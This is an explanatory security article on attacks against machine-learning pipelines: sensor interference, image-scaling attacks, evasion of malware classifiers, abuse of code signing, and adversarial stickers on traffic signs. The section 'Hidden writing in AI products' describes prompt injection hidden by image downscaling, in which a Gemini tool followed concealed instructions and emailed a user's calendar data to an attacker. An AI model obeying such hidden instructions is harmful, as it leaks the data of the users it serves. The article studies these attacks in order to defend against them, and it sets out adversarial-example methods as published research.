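| What falsifies the picture | Tag made on the sensor chip | Signature on the finished file |
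|---|---|---|
| Light, sound or radio waves acting on the sensor | Passes | Passes |
| Radio waves acting on the link | Fails | Passes |
| An outside raw file loaded from a memory card | No valid tag | Passes |
| A screen in front of the lens | Passes | Passes |

A MAC would therefore expose the GlitchHiker attack, but so did the plain checksum on the Raspberry Pi. The system responded wrongly, by dropping the damaged lines and using the rest of the frame. A receiver that checked a tag for each line and then did the same would produce the same purple stripe, so the receiver has to reject the whole frame.

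The MAC is useful against a more capable attacker who can connect directly to the link, as Oyama and colleagues did in experiments that Jiang and colleagues cite. Such an attacker can send false lines with a correct checksum, but not with a correct MAC.

### Checks before the signature

Shielding the cable with a conductive cover keeps most of an outside field away from the wires. Jiang and colleagues call this the first and most effective step against their attack, though they found the shielding in the cameras they tested weaker than expected. Shielding costs little and requires no software, but it does not protect against attacks that use light or sound.

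The image processor can detect missing data by counting the lines it receives, and MIPI Alliance already provides a frame counter and a timeout for the same purpose. Detecting interference inside the sensor requires a different test. Many sensors have a border of pixels covered to block light, so an unusual signal from these pixels suggests that something other than light is acting on the circuits. This test may miss a short pulse that disturbs only the lines in the middle of the image.

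Software can also look for the damage in the picture. Jiang and colleagues compared the colours of 30 normal and 30 attacked frames for each of six pictures. For one picture, the colour difference averaged 1.12 in normal frames and reached 3.97 under attack. A camera on a moving car would be harder to monitor, because the colours also change when the car enters a tunnel or a purple lorry pulls out in front. *SoK*, a 2026 survey of electromagnetic attacks on physical systems, identifies gaps in the research on both attacks and defences. It calls for more theory and for defences that also suit future systems, rather than more examples of vulnerable devices.

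A car may already measure distance with laser light or radar. If the camera shows an open road but the distance sensor detects a flat surface two metres ahead, the camera is probably pointed at a screen or a print. The comparison helps only if the attacker has not interfered with the distance sensor too.

**Two cameras.** Two cameras side by side see a nearby object in slightly different places. The shift between the two pictures is

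s = f · B / Z

where f is the focal length expressed in pixels, B the distance between the cameras and Z the distance to the object. Suppose, as a made-up example, that f is 1,000 pixels and the cameras are 0.3 metres apart. A pedestrian 10 metres away shifts by 30 pixels, a car at 20 metres by 15 and a house at 60 metres by 5. If all three are pictures on a screen 2 metres away, they all shift by 150 pixels, and the software can tell that the scene is flat and much too close.

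A second camera also helps against interference, because a purple stripe that appears in only one of the two pictures can't belong to the scene. This works best if the cameras have separate cables and are far enough apart that a single transmitter can't reach both. With two cameras, the software can detect a mismatch but can't determine which picture is wrong. A third camera would allow a majority vote. Extra cameras don't expose an altered traffic sign, because they all record it in the right place, at the right distance and with the same stickers.

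## Images that change content when software shrinks them

An attacker can prepare an image file that shows one thing at full size and another after software shrinks it. The file will pass every check on its origin and integrity if the attacker signs it with their own valid key or uploads it through their own account. The classifier then receives the shrunken image, which nobody who opened the file has seen.

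The receiver has to check the signature before preprocessing, so the check covers the large file, but the classifier's output depends on the small picture that software makes from it. An attacker needs control over individual pixels to exploit this gap. Anyone who uploads a picture to a website has that control, and Horshack had it when he got a Nikon to sign a prepared raw file. Someone who can only change the scene being photographed has little such control, because the lens and the image processor blend neighbouring points of the scene.

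Software often has to shrink pictures because most image classifiers accept only one size. Xiao, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *Seeing is Not Believing*, examined nine popular models and found that all of them had a fixed input size, often 224 by 224 pixels. Even a car with a built-in camera may have to shrink its pictures. A sample self-driving model from the chip maker Nvidia took pictures of 200 by 66 pixels, while the cameras Nvidia recommended for it produced pictures between 320 by 240 and 1928 by 1208 pixels.

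### How 1% of the pixels can decide the picture

Suppose software shrinks a picture from 2000 by 2000 pixels to 200 by 200. Each pixel of the small picture then stands for a 10 by 10 block of the original. *Nearest-neighbour scaling*, the simplest method, copies one pixel from each block and ignores the other 99. Someone who changes only the copied pixels, 1% of the picture, therefore determines everything the model receives. A person looking at the full-size picture may notice only a faint grain, because the other 99% of the pixels are unchanged.

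*Area averaging* takes the mean of all 100 pixels in the block, so changing one pixel by the full 255 brightness levels moves the mean by only 2.55. To darken a block from brightness 200 to 50, the attacker has to remove 150 × 100 = 15,000 levels in total, for example by turning 75 of the 100 pixels black, and the block then looks dark at full size too.

Quiring, Klein and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Preprocessing*, give a general formula. If software shrinks a picture by a factor β in each direction, and computes each new pixel from a window σ pixels wide, then the share of the original that it uses is

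r ≤ σ² / β²

For a factor of 10, this gives:

| Scaling method | Window width in pixels | Largest share of the picture used |
|---|---|---|
| Nearest neighbour | 1 | 1% |
| Bilinear, fixed window | 2 | 4% |
| Bicubic, fixed window | 4 | 16% |
| Area averaging | 10 | 100% |

Bilinear and bicubic scaling compute a weighted average in which pixels near the middle of the window count most, so the attacker can concentrate on changing those. The attacker also chooses the image's dimensions. Nearest-neighbour scaling from 4000 by 4000 pixels to 200 by 200 would use only 0.25% of the original pixels.

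Engineers call the underlying effect *aliasing*. When samples are taken too far apart, a fine pattern can look like a coarse one, which is why a striped shirt can produce false ripples on television. In a scaling attack, an attacker designs the fine pattern so that the samples form a particular picture.

### A wolf in a picture of a sheep

Xiao and colleagues were the first to describe the attack. They searched for the smallest change d to a picture x that makes its shrunken version match a chosen picture t:

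minimise ‖d‖ subject to |scale(x + d) − t| ≤ ε at every pixel

The classifier does not appear in this formula, so the attacker needs to know only the scaling method and the final size, and needs no gradient or other knowledge of the model. As with the false tumours in CT scans, the classifier correctly labels the picture it receives, which shows a wolf, although the person who opened the file saw a sheep.

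The attack worked against the default scaling methods of three widely used frameworks, Caffe, TensorFlow and Torch. Xiao and colleagues then tested commercial image recognition services from Microsoft Azure, Baidu, Aliyun and Tencent, none of which disclosed its scaling method or input size. To identify these, the researchers considered 100 sizes and six methods, which made 600 combinations. They could test four combinations with each picture, so they needed 150 pictures.

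In the main test, the researchers hid the same sheep in 935 pictures that originally had no sheep. Baidu, Aliyun and Tencent gave "sheep" or "goat" as the most confident answer every time. Azure returned several kinds of description, and its tags included "sheep" with a confidence above 0.9 for more than 60% of the pictures. Baidu, Aliyun and Tencent confirmed the problem and began to fix it. Microsoft acknowledged it and discussed possible solutions with the researchers.

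The attack has practical limits. A dark picture hidden in a white one leaves visible dots. If the image is only slightly larger than the model's input, the shrinking software ignores too few pixels to preserve the original's appearance. Cropping or blurring the image before shrinking it can also spoil the attack, though an attacker who knows about these steps can often allow for them.

### Scaling that uses every pixel

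Quiring and colleagues tested which scaling methods are safe. They made attack images from 600 photographs and asked 36 people what they saw in a selection of them. With the vulnerable methods in TensorFlow and OpenCV, a widely used image library, participants missed most of the hidden pictures when the scaling factor exceeded 5. They noticed the hidden picture every time with bilinear and bicubic scaling in Pillow, another image library.

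The difference comes from how the libraries implement methods of the same name. OpenCV's bilinear window was always 2 pixels wide, whereas Pillow widened its window in proportion to the scaling factor and so covered every pixel of the original. A developer therefore can't tell from the word "bilinear" whether the scaling is safe.

Area averaging was also an effective defense. The researchers designed two adaptive attacks against it, and both produced the intended label for every image, but only by overwriting most of what a person would see. The attack designed to change as few pixels as possible still typically changed about half of them, and never fewer than 28%.

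These tests count an attack as a failure if a person can see it, which matters only when a person looks at the images. If only software inspects a website's uploads, the attacker can upload the wolf openly. Safe scaling doesn't prevent this, because it makes the small picture resemble the large one without checking whether what the large one shows is true.

Area averaging doesn't stop ordinary adversarial perturbations. When it shrinks a block of 100 pixels to one, raising all 100 by one level raises their mean by one level. An attacker can therefore compute a perturbation for the small image and apply each pixel's change to every pixel of the matching block in the large one.

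Quiring and colleagues built a filter for systems that have to keep a vulnerable scaling method. It replaces each pixel that the scaling will use with the median of nearby pixels that the scaling will ignore. The filter defeated all the standard attacks, and the classifier again gave the original photograph's label for at least 99.6% of the attacked pictures. Attackers who knew about the filter had to change around 40% of the pixels near each one the scaling uses before they had much success, and changing 20% already left clear traces. The filter slowed the scaling noticeably but still took far less time than the classifier.

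Quiring and colleagues call this a rare success among defences in adversarial machine learning. They attribute it to the simplicity of scaling, which follows a short fixed formula that a person can analyse completely, something nobody can yet do for a deep network.

### Hidden writing in AI products

Scaling attacks reappeared in products built on models that read both text and images. In *prompt injection*, an attacker places text in the data given to such a model, which treats the text as an instruction. A sign in the street can carry such text too, but a scaling attack hides it from the user.

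*Weaponizing image scaling against production AI systems* (2025), a report by the security firm Trail of Bits, describes successful attacks on Google's Gemini command-line tool, Gemini's web and programming interfaces, Google's developer platform Vertex AI Studio, and Google Assistant on an Android phone. The attack also worked on Genspark, an AI assistant from another company.

In the most serious demonstration, a user gave the command-line tool a harmless-looking picture. The tool showed no preview. When software shrank the picture, written instructions appeared in it. The model followed them and sent the user's Google Calendar data to the attacker's email address through Zapier, a service that connects applications, without asking the user to confirm.

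Google reportedly did not consider the attack a security vulnerability in its default configuration, because users had to override safety settings for it to succeed. The source is AllMind AI's *Honey, I shrunk the image and now I'm pwned*, an investor-news summary that paraphrases Google without quoting anyone, so it is weak evidence of what the company said. Neither Trail of Bits nor SecurityWeek's *AI Systems Vulnerable to Prompt Injection via Image Scaling Attack* reports a reply from Google or Genspark.

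The two accounts are compatible. Trail of Bits used Zapier's default configuration, which set the Google tool to approve every action automatically, so the setting could be standard for Zapier and still override Google's default. Requiring confirmation would probably have stopped the theft of the calendar data, and Trail of Bits considers such controls the strongest defence. But confirmation doesn't remove the hidden content, so a model that only labels pictures would still give the wrong label, with no action for the user to confirm.

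*Chameleon* (2025) describes a later version of the attack, in which a program adjusts the picture in response to the model's answers. In the paper's own tests, the program succeeded 84.5% of the time across several scaling factors, compared with 32.1% for attacks without this adjustment.

### From the verified file to the classified picture

As with camera frames, an operator should check the signature on the file as received and make the model's input from that same copy. This guards against changes by outsiders, but not against a signer who prepared the picture dishonestly.

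The gap disappears if the software doesn't shrink images. Trail of Bits recommends limiting the dimensions of uploads instead of scaling them. Xiao and colleagues consider it reasonable to reject images that don't match the model's input size when they come from sensors with a fixed format, but not on websites where people upload all kinds of pictures. A camera could also shrink the frame before signing it, so that the receiver verifies the same picture the model classifies. But the signed picture would suit only models with that input size, and investigators couldn't recover the lost detail.

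If an image must be scaled, the method should use every pixel, preferably with equal weight. This averaging may blur details that a classifier needs, such as the number on a distant speed limit sign. Remnants of an attack can also survive in the smaller image and cause a wrong label, even if it isn't the one the attacker wanted.

Trail of Bits warns against relying on the least vulnerable scaling method, because attacks are not limited to the three methods its own software can exploit (nearest-neighbour, bilinear and bicubic). Area averaging is not one of those three, so the warning does not refute the good results for it. However, Quiring and colleagues hid whole pictures, not text. A model might read text too faint for a person to notice at full size, and averaging would preserve that text.

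The operator should also display and store the exact picture that the model receives. Vertex AI Studio displayed the large version while the model worked from the small one, so even a careful user was inspecting the wrong picture. The display software must not rescale the picture again, because web browsers use their own scaling methods. Xiao and colleagues warn that a fraudster could exploit differences in scaling with a scanned contract that shows different terms on two people's screens.

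An uncompressed input of 224 by 224 pixels takes only about 150 kB to store, but at 30 frames a second that comes to about 16 GB an hour, so a car might keep only the last few minutes. Nobody can watch these pictures while driving, and an ordinary adversarial perturbation would be as hard to see in the small picture as in the large one. The saved pictures are mainly useful afterwards, when an investigator wants to know what the model was given.

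Software can compare the two versions. Xiao and colleagues measured how similar the spread of brightness values was before and after scaling. In one example, the similarity was 0.96 for an ordinary picture and 0.50 for an attack image. An attacker could probably raise the attack image's score by choosing two pictures with similar brightness. *On the Detection of Image-Scaling Attacks in Machine Learning* (2023) develops stronger tests. It also points out that detection, unlike safe scaling alone, lets an operator search existing collections for attacks and perhaps identify the attacker. Quiring and colleagues object that a system relying on detection still has to handle the inputs it rejects.

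*Scale-Induced Semantic Shift in Visual Prompt Injection Against VLMs and Web Agents* (2026) uses a more direct test for models that read instructions. The test gives the model the same file at its original size and after the transformation, then checks whether an instruction appears only in the second response. An operator could run this test before releasing a product, but running it on every upload would roughly double the computation.

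The preprocessing code needs the same protection as the rest of the data path. Someone who can change a scaling setting can make a safe system vulnerable without altering the model or any signed file. A developer can also do this by accident, because default settings differ between libraries. In the versions that Quiring and colleagues examined, PyTorch used bilinear scaling by default, while Pillow used on its own defaulted to nearest neighbour. Attestation should therefore cover the image library, its version and its settings as well as the model.

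Black Hat Europe's *Weaponizing Image Scaling Against Production AI Systems* (2025), the summary of a conference talk, extends the problem beyond scaling to audio conversion and to dithering, which imitates missing colours with patterns of dots. Someone has to test each of these steps for content that appears only after the step has run, and repeat the tests after every update.

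## Malware scanners, where the attacker writes the input

An attacker who writes a malicious program and emails it doesn't need to tamper with anything in transit. The file arrives unaltered from the account that sent it, so it passes both integrity and authenticity checks. In an identity check, an impostor who owns the phone still has to pretend that the video came from its camera, but a malware author can do harm without lying about where the file came from.

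Commercial antivirus companies keep their designs secret, but as far as outsiders can tell, a typical scanner works in three stages (Ponte, Demetrio and colleagues, 2026, *Windows Malware Detector as a Compound AI System*). It first checks the file for byte patterns from known malware, which antivirus companies call "signatures" and which are unrelated to digital signatures. This takes hundredths of a second. A trained classifier then examines the file without running it. If the verdict is still uncertain, the scanner runs the program in an isolated environment and monitors what it does, which often takes several seconds.

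Patterns match only malware that somebody has already analysed. The scanner uses a classifier to catch new malware, but the classifier is vulnerable to adversarial inputs, as image classifiers are.

### Edits that keep the program working

An attacker who perturbs an image looks for the most damaging change within a size limit ε. The malware author has a different problem:

find an edit t in T such that f(t(x)) = "harmless"

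Here x is the malicious program, f the classifier, and T the set of edits after which the program still runs and does the same damage. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System to Transferable Adversarial Attacks* (Nasr, Fratantonio and colleagues, 2025) explains why the edits no longer have a size limit. People decide what a picture shows, so a picture altered beyond recognition no longer counts as an adversarial example. Whether a program is malicious depends on what it does, so one that still steals passwords after 1,000 of its bytes have changed is still malware. The victim also never saw the original, so has nothing to compare the altered program with.

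In one respect, a malware author has less freedom than someone altering an image. Changing a single byte can make a program crash, whereas any pixel can be made one level brighter without spoiling the picture. The edited file must also keep a valid internal structure and a file type that the operating system recognises. The attacker therefore can't simply follow the gradient, and has to search among edits that keep the file valid and working.

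Many malware classifiers work from a list of measurements of the file, such as its size and the outside functions it calls, rather than from the file itself. An attacker who alters only these numbers may end up with a list that no working program could produce. *Certifiably robust malware detectors by design* (2025) distinguishes these "feature space" attacks from "problem space" attacks, which produce an actual file. It also calls defences that cover only small perturbations unrealistic for malware. An attacker can make the file ten times as large, so a proof that no change smaller than ε can fool the classifier offers little protection.

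### The Cylance bypass

CylancePROTECT, an antivirus product from BlackBerry, used a neural network to separate harmful programs from harmless ones. In July 2019 the Australian security firm Skylight Cyber announced that the network gave far too much weight to text found in one popular, harmless program. When the researchers added such text to malicious files, the files did the same damage but received much better scores. One well-known hacking tool rose from −852 to 999 on a scale from −1000 (most malicious) to +1000 (most harmless).

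Skylight Cyber's *Cylance, I Kill You!* (2019) reports that the method worked on all ten of the most common malicious programs of May 2019. In a larger test, the product passed 340 of 384 malicious files (88.54%) as harmless. The researchers suspected that Cylance had trained the network to stop raising false alarms about the popular program, and had made it too lenient towards anything similar.

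BlackBerry (2019) confirmed the fault but denied that it was a universal bypass, saying that the technique defeated one of the product's anti-malware components in certain circumstances. Skylight Cyber, however, had run altered programs on machines protected by Cylance and reported that no other component stopped them. According to *Cylance Antivirus Products Susceptible to Concatenation Bypass* (2019), a notice from CERT Coordination Center, which coordinates the handling of software flaws in the US, the technique succeeded 50% of the time in the supplier's own tests. At that rate an attacker would need only a few attempts. The notice adds that unsophisticated attackers could use the method because they didn't have to rewrite the malware.

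To fix the bypass, BlackBerry added checks against manipulation to the software that extracts the measurements, changed the model to detect when a few measurements dominated the score, and removed the measurements that were easiest to manipulate. Customers received the update automatically from 21 July. In September, BlackBerry's *Bypass Remediation Independently Validated* (2019) announced that the test laboratory SE Labs had tried the original technique and some others on the latest version, and that the product had caught every altered file. BlackBerry had requested the test, and its summary doesn't give the number of files. Skylight Cyber wrote that month that the bypass still worked on the home edition, and that it had been unable to check the business edition.

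The CERT Coordination Center expected the update to stop the published version of the attack and make similar ones harder to find, but thought the remaining measurements "almost certainly provide adequate freedom for tampering". It based this view mainly on experience with image classifiers, since it knew of no public evidence on whether the structure of program files would restrict an attacker more.

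### Later studies of evasion

There is now plenty of evidence on attacks that alter program files, although success rates depend heavily on the classifier under attack. In *Building an Adversarial Malware Dataset by Family and Type*, Košťál and Jureček (2026) ran five automatic tools on RawMal-TF, a public collection of real Windows malware. They measured success against a classifier trained on the 2018 version of EMBER, a standard research dataset. The classifier had caught 18,750 of the original files in the part of the collection sorted by malware family, but it missed altered versions of 98.35% of them. In the part sorted by type, it missed 92.20%. The tool that enlarged files the most increased their size in this second part by more than 1,000% on average. A change that large would be unacceptable in an image perturbation, but it doesn't matter much to a malware author.

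The 2018 classifier was an easy target because it had recognised only 42.1% of the unaltered malware in the first part. A classifier trained on the 2024 version of EMBER recognised 97.6%, and the tools had much less success against it. Most of the leading commercial products also resisted the altered files. Košťál and Jureček did not check whether the altered files still ran, so some of the apparent successes may be broken, harmless programs.

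*REPLICANT* (2026) tests a more realistic attacker, who sees only the classifier's verdict, not its scores or training data. The attacking program learns by trial and error which edits to make and when to submit the file for another verdict, and it can apply what it learns to other files and detectors. It succeeded 78.8% of the time on average across seven Android malware detectors.

Malware authors also get past scanners without help from researchers. Joyce, Zak and colleagues (2025), in *EMBER2024*, collected 6,315 malicious files that none of about 70 antivirus products flagged when someone first uploaded them to VirusTotal, a website that scans files with many products at once. At least five products flagged each file in a later scan. In the ordinary test, the researchers' own classifier scored a random malicious file as more suspicious than a random harmless one 99.7% of the time. With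 the 6,315 evasive files, this fell to 95.4%, so the classifier got the order wrong about 15 times as often.

An attacker can sometimes get malware through by fooling the model that chooses the scanner, rather than the scanner itself. Gmail has too many attachments to run every specialised scanner on each one, so it uses a small model called Magika, among other checks, to identify the file type and choose the scanner. The version that Nasr and colleagues attacked read only 1,536 bytes of each file, whatever its size. They experimented on 1,130 files of 113 types. For seven common formats, they also made sure that the altered files stayed valid, and changing 13 bytes was enough to make Magika misidentify 90% of those files. With Google's permission, they got a malicious PDF through Gmail to their own account. That was only one file, and they had chosen one that popular scanners didn't recognise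 and had also disguised it from Gmail's other file-type checks.

Google has since changed Magika so that a secret key scrambles the bytes before the model reads them. This makes Google's model differ from any copy that an attacker can train, which weakens transfer attacks, but it doesn't authenticate the file. An attacker with 512 substitute models and 50 changed bytes now succeeds about 20% of the time. Nasr and colleagues admit that a motivated attacker could change more bytes, and they aimed only to ensure that Magika was no longer the weakest part of the system.

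A scanner with several stages protects better than a classifier alone, but by less than one might expect from the number of stages. Ponte and colleagues built a three-stage scanner and attacked it with altered versions of 700 malicious files. In the standard configuration, the byte patterns stopped about 75% of the attacks when the attacker did not account for them, but only about 25% when the attacker knew the patterns and avoided them. This configuration was the most robust overall because it ran every program that the first two stages had not flagged, which took at least four seconds per file on average. Faster configurations let the classifier clear files by itself, so fooling the classifier was enough to evade the whole scanner.

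### Asking who published the program

Authentication can't show whether a program is harmful, but it lets users consider an easier question, which is whether they trust its publisher. In *code signing*, the publisher signs the finished program, and the operating system checks the signature before running the program. The standard on Windows is Microsoft's Authenticode. A publisher's certificate verifies a name, not the safety of the program. *Issued for Abuse* (2018), a study of the underground trade in signing certificates, points out that criminals who obtain a certificate can therefore validly sign malicious code.

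Microsoft's *Exposing Fox Tempest* (2026) describes a group that charged customers to sign their malware with certificates it had fraudulently obtained from Microsoft's own signing platform. The group created more than a thousand certificates, using hundreds of accounts on Microsoft's cloud. The malware posed as familiar products such as Teams and Webex, according to Malwarebytes' *Fake malware-signing service Fox Tempest dismantled by Microsoft*, and spread ransomware and password-stealing software to hospitals, schools, government offices and financial firms. Microsoft disrupted the service in May 2026, revoked over a thousand certificates and, as TechRadar's *Microsoft takes down 'Fox Tempest' cybercrime service* reports, took legal action.

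Revoking a certificate stops further use of it, but somebody has to notice the abuse first. The certificates were also short-lived, which normally limits the damage from a stolen one but helps little against a group that can keep obtaining new ones.

An *allow-list* is stricter than a rule that accepts any valid signature. It names the publishers, or the individual files, that a computer may run, and blocks everything else. The software recognises an individual file by its hash, so an attacker gains nothing by making malware resemble an approved program. The harmless text that fooled Cylance would only have given the file another hash that wasn't on the list. The rules compare as follows:

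| Program | Any valid signature | Approved publishers | Approved files |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsigned malware with harmless text added | Blocked | Blocked | Blocked |
| Malware signed in the name of an unknown firm | Runs until revocation | Blocked | Blocked |
| Malware signed with an approved publisher's stolen key | Runs until revocation | Runs until revocation | Blocked |
| Signed update to an approved program | Runs | Runs | Blocked until approved |
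| Useful program from an author without a certificate | Blocked | Blocked | Blocked until approved |

The last two rows show the drawbacks of this protection. Suppose a company uses 300 programs, each updated monthly. Approving individual files then means 3,600 decisions a year, or 600 hours at ten minutes each. If the company automatically accepts signed updates from the publishers of 250 of those programs, 600 decisions and 100 hours remain, but the company is exposed to the theft of any of those publishers' keys. While an urgent security update waits for approval, the program remains vulnerable to the flaw the update fixes.

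A company that refuses all unsigned software also blocks tools its staff wrote, older programs whose makers no longer exist, and free software from volunteers who never bought a certificate. Small developers have to prove their identity and renew their certificates, or lose customers. An allow-list of programs also doesn't stop an approved program from opening a malicious document.

These drawbacks are smallest on machines that do one job. BD's *Product Security Bulletin for CylancePROTECT® Bypass Vulnerability* warned that some of the company's medical products included workstations running the Cylance software. Such a workstation probably needs only a few programs that rarely change, so its maker could list them all. A general scanner can't rely on such a list, because it has to judge software from publishers that nobody has approved yet. It can still use signatures as a clue. The classifier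 in *EMBER2024* uses the number of certificates on a program and the date of the latest one, along with thousands of other measurements.

### Spam and phishing

The sender of a spam or phishing message also writes the whole input, but the message has to persuade a person after it passes the filter. A phishing page must still look like the bank's website, a constraint that malware authors don't face. The attacker's changes can still be quite visible, like the cropped and blurred images that Vassilev and colleagues describe, as long as they don't make the victim suspicious. Authentication helps against forged addresses, because a mail server can sign messages on behalf of its domain, the part of the address after the @ sign. But a fraudster can register a similar-looking domain and sign the messages correctly, or send them from a hijacked account. Accepting mail only from known senders would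 block most of these messages, but it would also block every first message from a new customer, patient or job applicant.

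## Stickers on traffic signs

Anyone can reach a traffic sign, and a car has to act on what its camera records there. If someone puts stickers on a stop sign, a working camera records them accurately because they are physically there. The image then passes every check between the camera and the model, but the classifier can still mistake the stop sign for a speed limit sign.

The road authority put up the sign as a message to drivers, but the sign carries no authentication tag, so a camera can't check whether the sign still looks the way the authority left it.

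An attacker at the roadside can change only the surface of an object, and doesn't control the lighting or the camera's distance and angle. A change of one brightness level can be enough in a digital attack, but here it would be lost in the camera's own errors. *Physical Adversarial Attack meets Computer Vision* (2022), a survey, adds that traffic signs have plain surfaces, so changes strong enough for a camera to pick up are also very noticeable.

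### Printed perturbations that faded with distance

By 2017 researchers had fooled classifiers with photographs of printed adversarial images, taken from close up. Lu, Sibai and colleagues (2017), in *NO Need to Worry about Adversarial Examples in Object Detection*, argued that such attacks would fail against a moving car, because its distance from a sign keeps changing and a perturbation works only at some distances. They perturbed pictures of stop signs to fool the object detector YOLO, printed them on A4 paper and photographed the prints.

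From 0.5 metres, YOLO found 65% of the unaltered signs but 29% of those altered with an iterative attack. From 1.5 metres, it found 28% of the unaltered signs and 27% of the altered ones, so the perturbation made almost no difference. The perturbation was a fine pattern, which a camera with a fixed number of pixels loses as it moves away.

The evidence is weaker than the paper's title suggests. At 1.5 metres, YOLO missed most of the unaltered signs too, so there were few detections for an attack to prevent. One attack on a classifier produced a coarser pattern and worked better from 1.5 metres than from 0.5. Lu and colleagues also used methods that optimise a perturbation for a single picture. They asked whether anyone could construct an adversarial example that worked under most viewing conditions. If not, they thought adversarial examples might turn out to be "a curiosity with little practical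 impact".

### Averaging over many views

Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues (2017), in *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples*, showed that such examples exist. Their method, *expectation over transformation*, looks for a perturbation that works on average over the many ways a camera might see it:

minimise over d: average over t of [ loss(f(t(x + d)), y\*) + λ · D(t(x + d), t(x)) ]

As in a digital attack, f is the classifier, x the original and d the perturbation. The other terms are:

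- t is a transformation, such as a rotation, a change of size, a change of brightness or added noise. The attacker chooses the range of transformations and draws from it at random. For a solid object, t also covers the calculation of how the object looks from a particular viewpoint.
- y\* is the label the attacker wants.
- D measures how different the altered and original objects look after the same transformation, since that is the difference an observer would see.
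- λ sets how much weight the attacker gives to keeping the change inconspicuous.

The program can't average over every possible view, so at each step it draws a few transformations, computes the gradient for each, and follows the average. *The Outline of Deception* (Ji, Hu and colleagues, 2025), for example, uses four per step. Each rotates the sign by up to 15 degrees either way and changes its size and contrast by up to 10% and its brightness by up to 20%.

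A made-up example shows the effect of averaging. Suppose one perturbation gives the attacker's label a probability of 99% from 10 metres but only 5% from 20 metres, and another gives it 80% from both. With the usual loss, −ln(probability), the first perturbation has an average loss of (0.01 + 3.00) / 2 ≈ 1.50 and the second 0.22. The program therefore chooses the second, although the first is better from 10 metres.

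Athalye and colleagues tested the method on a 3D-printed turtle, with a surface pattern computed to make a standard image classifier label it a rifle. In 100 photographs from many viewpoints, the classifier labelled it a rifle 82 times, another wrong object 16 times and a turtle twice. A baseball designed to be labelled an espresso was labelled one in 59 of 100 photographs. A wider range of transformations generally requires a larger perturbation, so an attacker who wants to fool cars at every distance has to accept a more visible change.

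### The stop sign experiment

Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2017), in *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification*, applied the same idea to real road signs. Their objective has three parts:

minimise over d: λ‖M·d‖ + NPS(M·d) + average over i of loss(f(xᵢ + Tᵢ(M·d)), y\*)

The average at the end again covers many views. Each xᵢ is a picture of the sign under different conditions, and Tᵢ turns and scales the perturbation to fit that picture. Athalye and colleagues had simulated all their transformations, but a simulation can miss physical effects, so Eykholt and colleagues also photographed a real sign from different distances and angles and in different light.

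M is the *mask*, a grid with a 1 wherever a sticker may go and a 0 everywhere else. Multiplying d by M confines the perturbation to the stickers, which is necessary because the attacker can't repaint what is behind the sign. To decide where to put the stickers, the researchers first computed a perturbation over the whole sign, with a penalty that favoured changing few pixels. The remaining changes showed where the classifier was most sensitive. They then computed a new perturbation for stickers in those places, shaped like the graffiti that people expect on signs and ignore. The term λ‖M·d‖ keeps this perturbation small.

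NPS, the *non-printability score*, penalises colours that a printer cannot produce. For each colour in the perturbation, the program multiplies that colour's distances from all the printable colours, then adds up the products. A printable colour has a distance of zero from itself, so its product is zero and it adds no penalty.

The researchers attacked two classifiers they had built themselves, using full knowledge of both. LISA-CNN distinguished 17 common American signs and classified 91% of its test images correctly. The researchers trained GTSRB-CNN on a German dataset after replacing its stop signs with American ones, and its accuracy was 95.7%.

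In the laboratory, the researchers photographed each sign from 15 combinations of distance and angle, up to 40 feet (12 metres) away and 60 degrees to the side. For the drive-by test, they mounted a phone on a car and drove straight towards the sign from about 250 feet (76 metres), at no more than 20 miles an hour (32 km/h). They classified every tenth frame. The percentages show how often the classifier gave exactly the label the attacker had chosen:

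| Altered sign | Classifier | Chosen label | Laboratory | Drive-by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stop sign, printed poster | LISA-CNN | Speed limit 45 | 100% | 100% |
| Stop sign, black and white stickers | LISA-CNN | Speed limit 45 | 100% | 84.8% |
| Stop sign, stickers imitating graffiti of "love" and "hate" | LISA-CNN | Speed limit 45 | 66.7% | Not reported |
| Right-turn sign, poster with an altered arrow | LISA-CNN | Stop | 73.3% | Not reported |
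| Stop sign, black and white stickers | GTSRB-CNN | Speed limit 80 | 80% | 87.5% |

The often-quoted 100% and 84.8% are correct, but they describe one set of stickers and one classifier. Each laboratory percentage is based on only 15 photographs. The graffiti version failed to fool the classifier in five of its 15, and four of those five were taken from 5 feet away, when a car would already be at the sign. Eykholt and colleagues expected a car to take a majority vote over several frames, and a wrong label in 84.8% of frames would win that vote.

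The experiment's main weakness is that a person cropped every picture to the sign before the classifier received it. The researchers later repeated the test of the black and white stickers with partly random crops. LISA-CNN gave the attacker's chosen label in 70% of cases and any wrong label in 90%. For GTSRB-CNN, the figures were 60% and 100%.

### Signs that a detector has to find first

The camera image in a moving car isn't already cropped to the sign, so the software has to find the sign as well as classify it. The group that had raised the objection about distance raised this one too, in October 2017. *Standard detectors aren't (currently) fooled by physical adversarial stop signs* reports that the detectors YOLO and Faster R-CNN still recognised the stop signs with stickers. The paper argues that a detector is harder to attack because it draws its own box around the sign, and the position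 of that box varies.

In December, the group partly answered its own objection. *Adversarial Examples that Fool Detectors* (Lu, Sibai and Fabry, 2017) presented examples, including physical objects, that fooled both detectors, though they needed large perturbations.

Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2018), in *Physical Adversarial Examples for Object Detectors*, adapted their method to hide a stop sign from YOLO v2, which divides the picture into 19 by 19 cells and considers five boxes in each, or 1,805 in all. The attack reduces the highest "stop sign" probability among these boxes until it falls below the detector's threshold for reporting a sign. The researchers also moved and rotated the sign at random during the calculation, because their earlier perturbations had failed as soon as the sign changed position in the picture.

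In outdoor videos, YOLO v2 missed the sign in 63.5% of frames when it had two stickers on it and in 72.5% when a full poster covered it. On the same videos, Faster R-CNN, which the perturbations weren't optimised for, missed the sign in only 18.9% of frames with the stickers and 40.2% with the poster. An attacker who doesn't know which detector a car uses would therefore do much worse, especially with stickers.

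The videos also began only 30 feet (9 metres) from the sign, and a car at 50 km/h covers that distance in about 0.7 seconds. A car that had recognised the sign earlier would already be braking, so the test doesn't show that a car would miss the sign while it still had time to stop. Eykholt and colleagues tested the detector on its own and left open whether the attack would defeat a complete driving system.

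*ShapeShifter* (2018) describes a similar attack computed directly for Faster R-CNN, which also succeeded. A person would probably notice the changes but still recognise a stop sign. Together these replies refute the claim that no perturbation can survive a change of distance or fool a detector, but the changes had to be large, which supports the more modest part of the objection.

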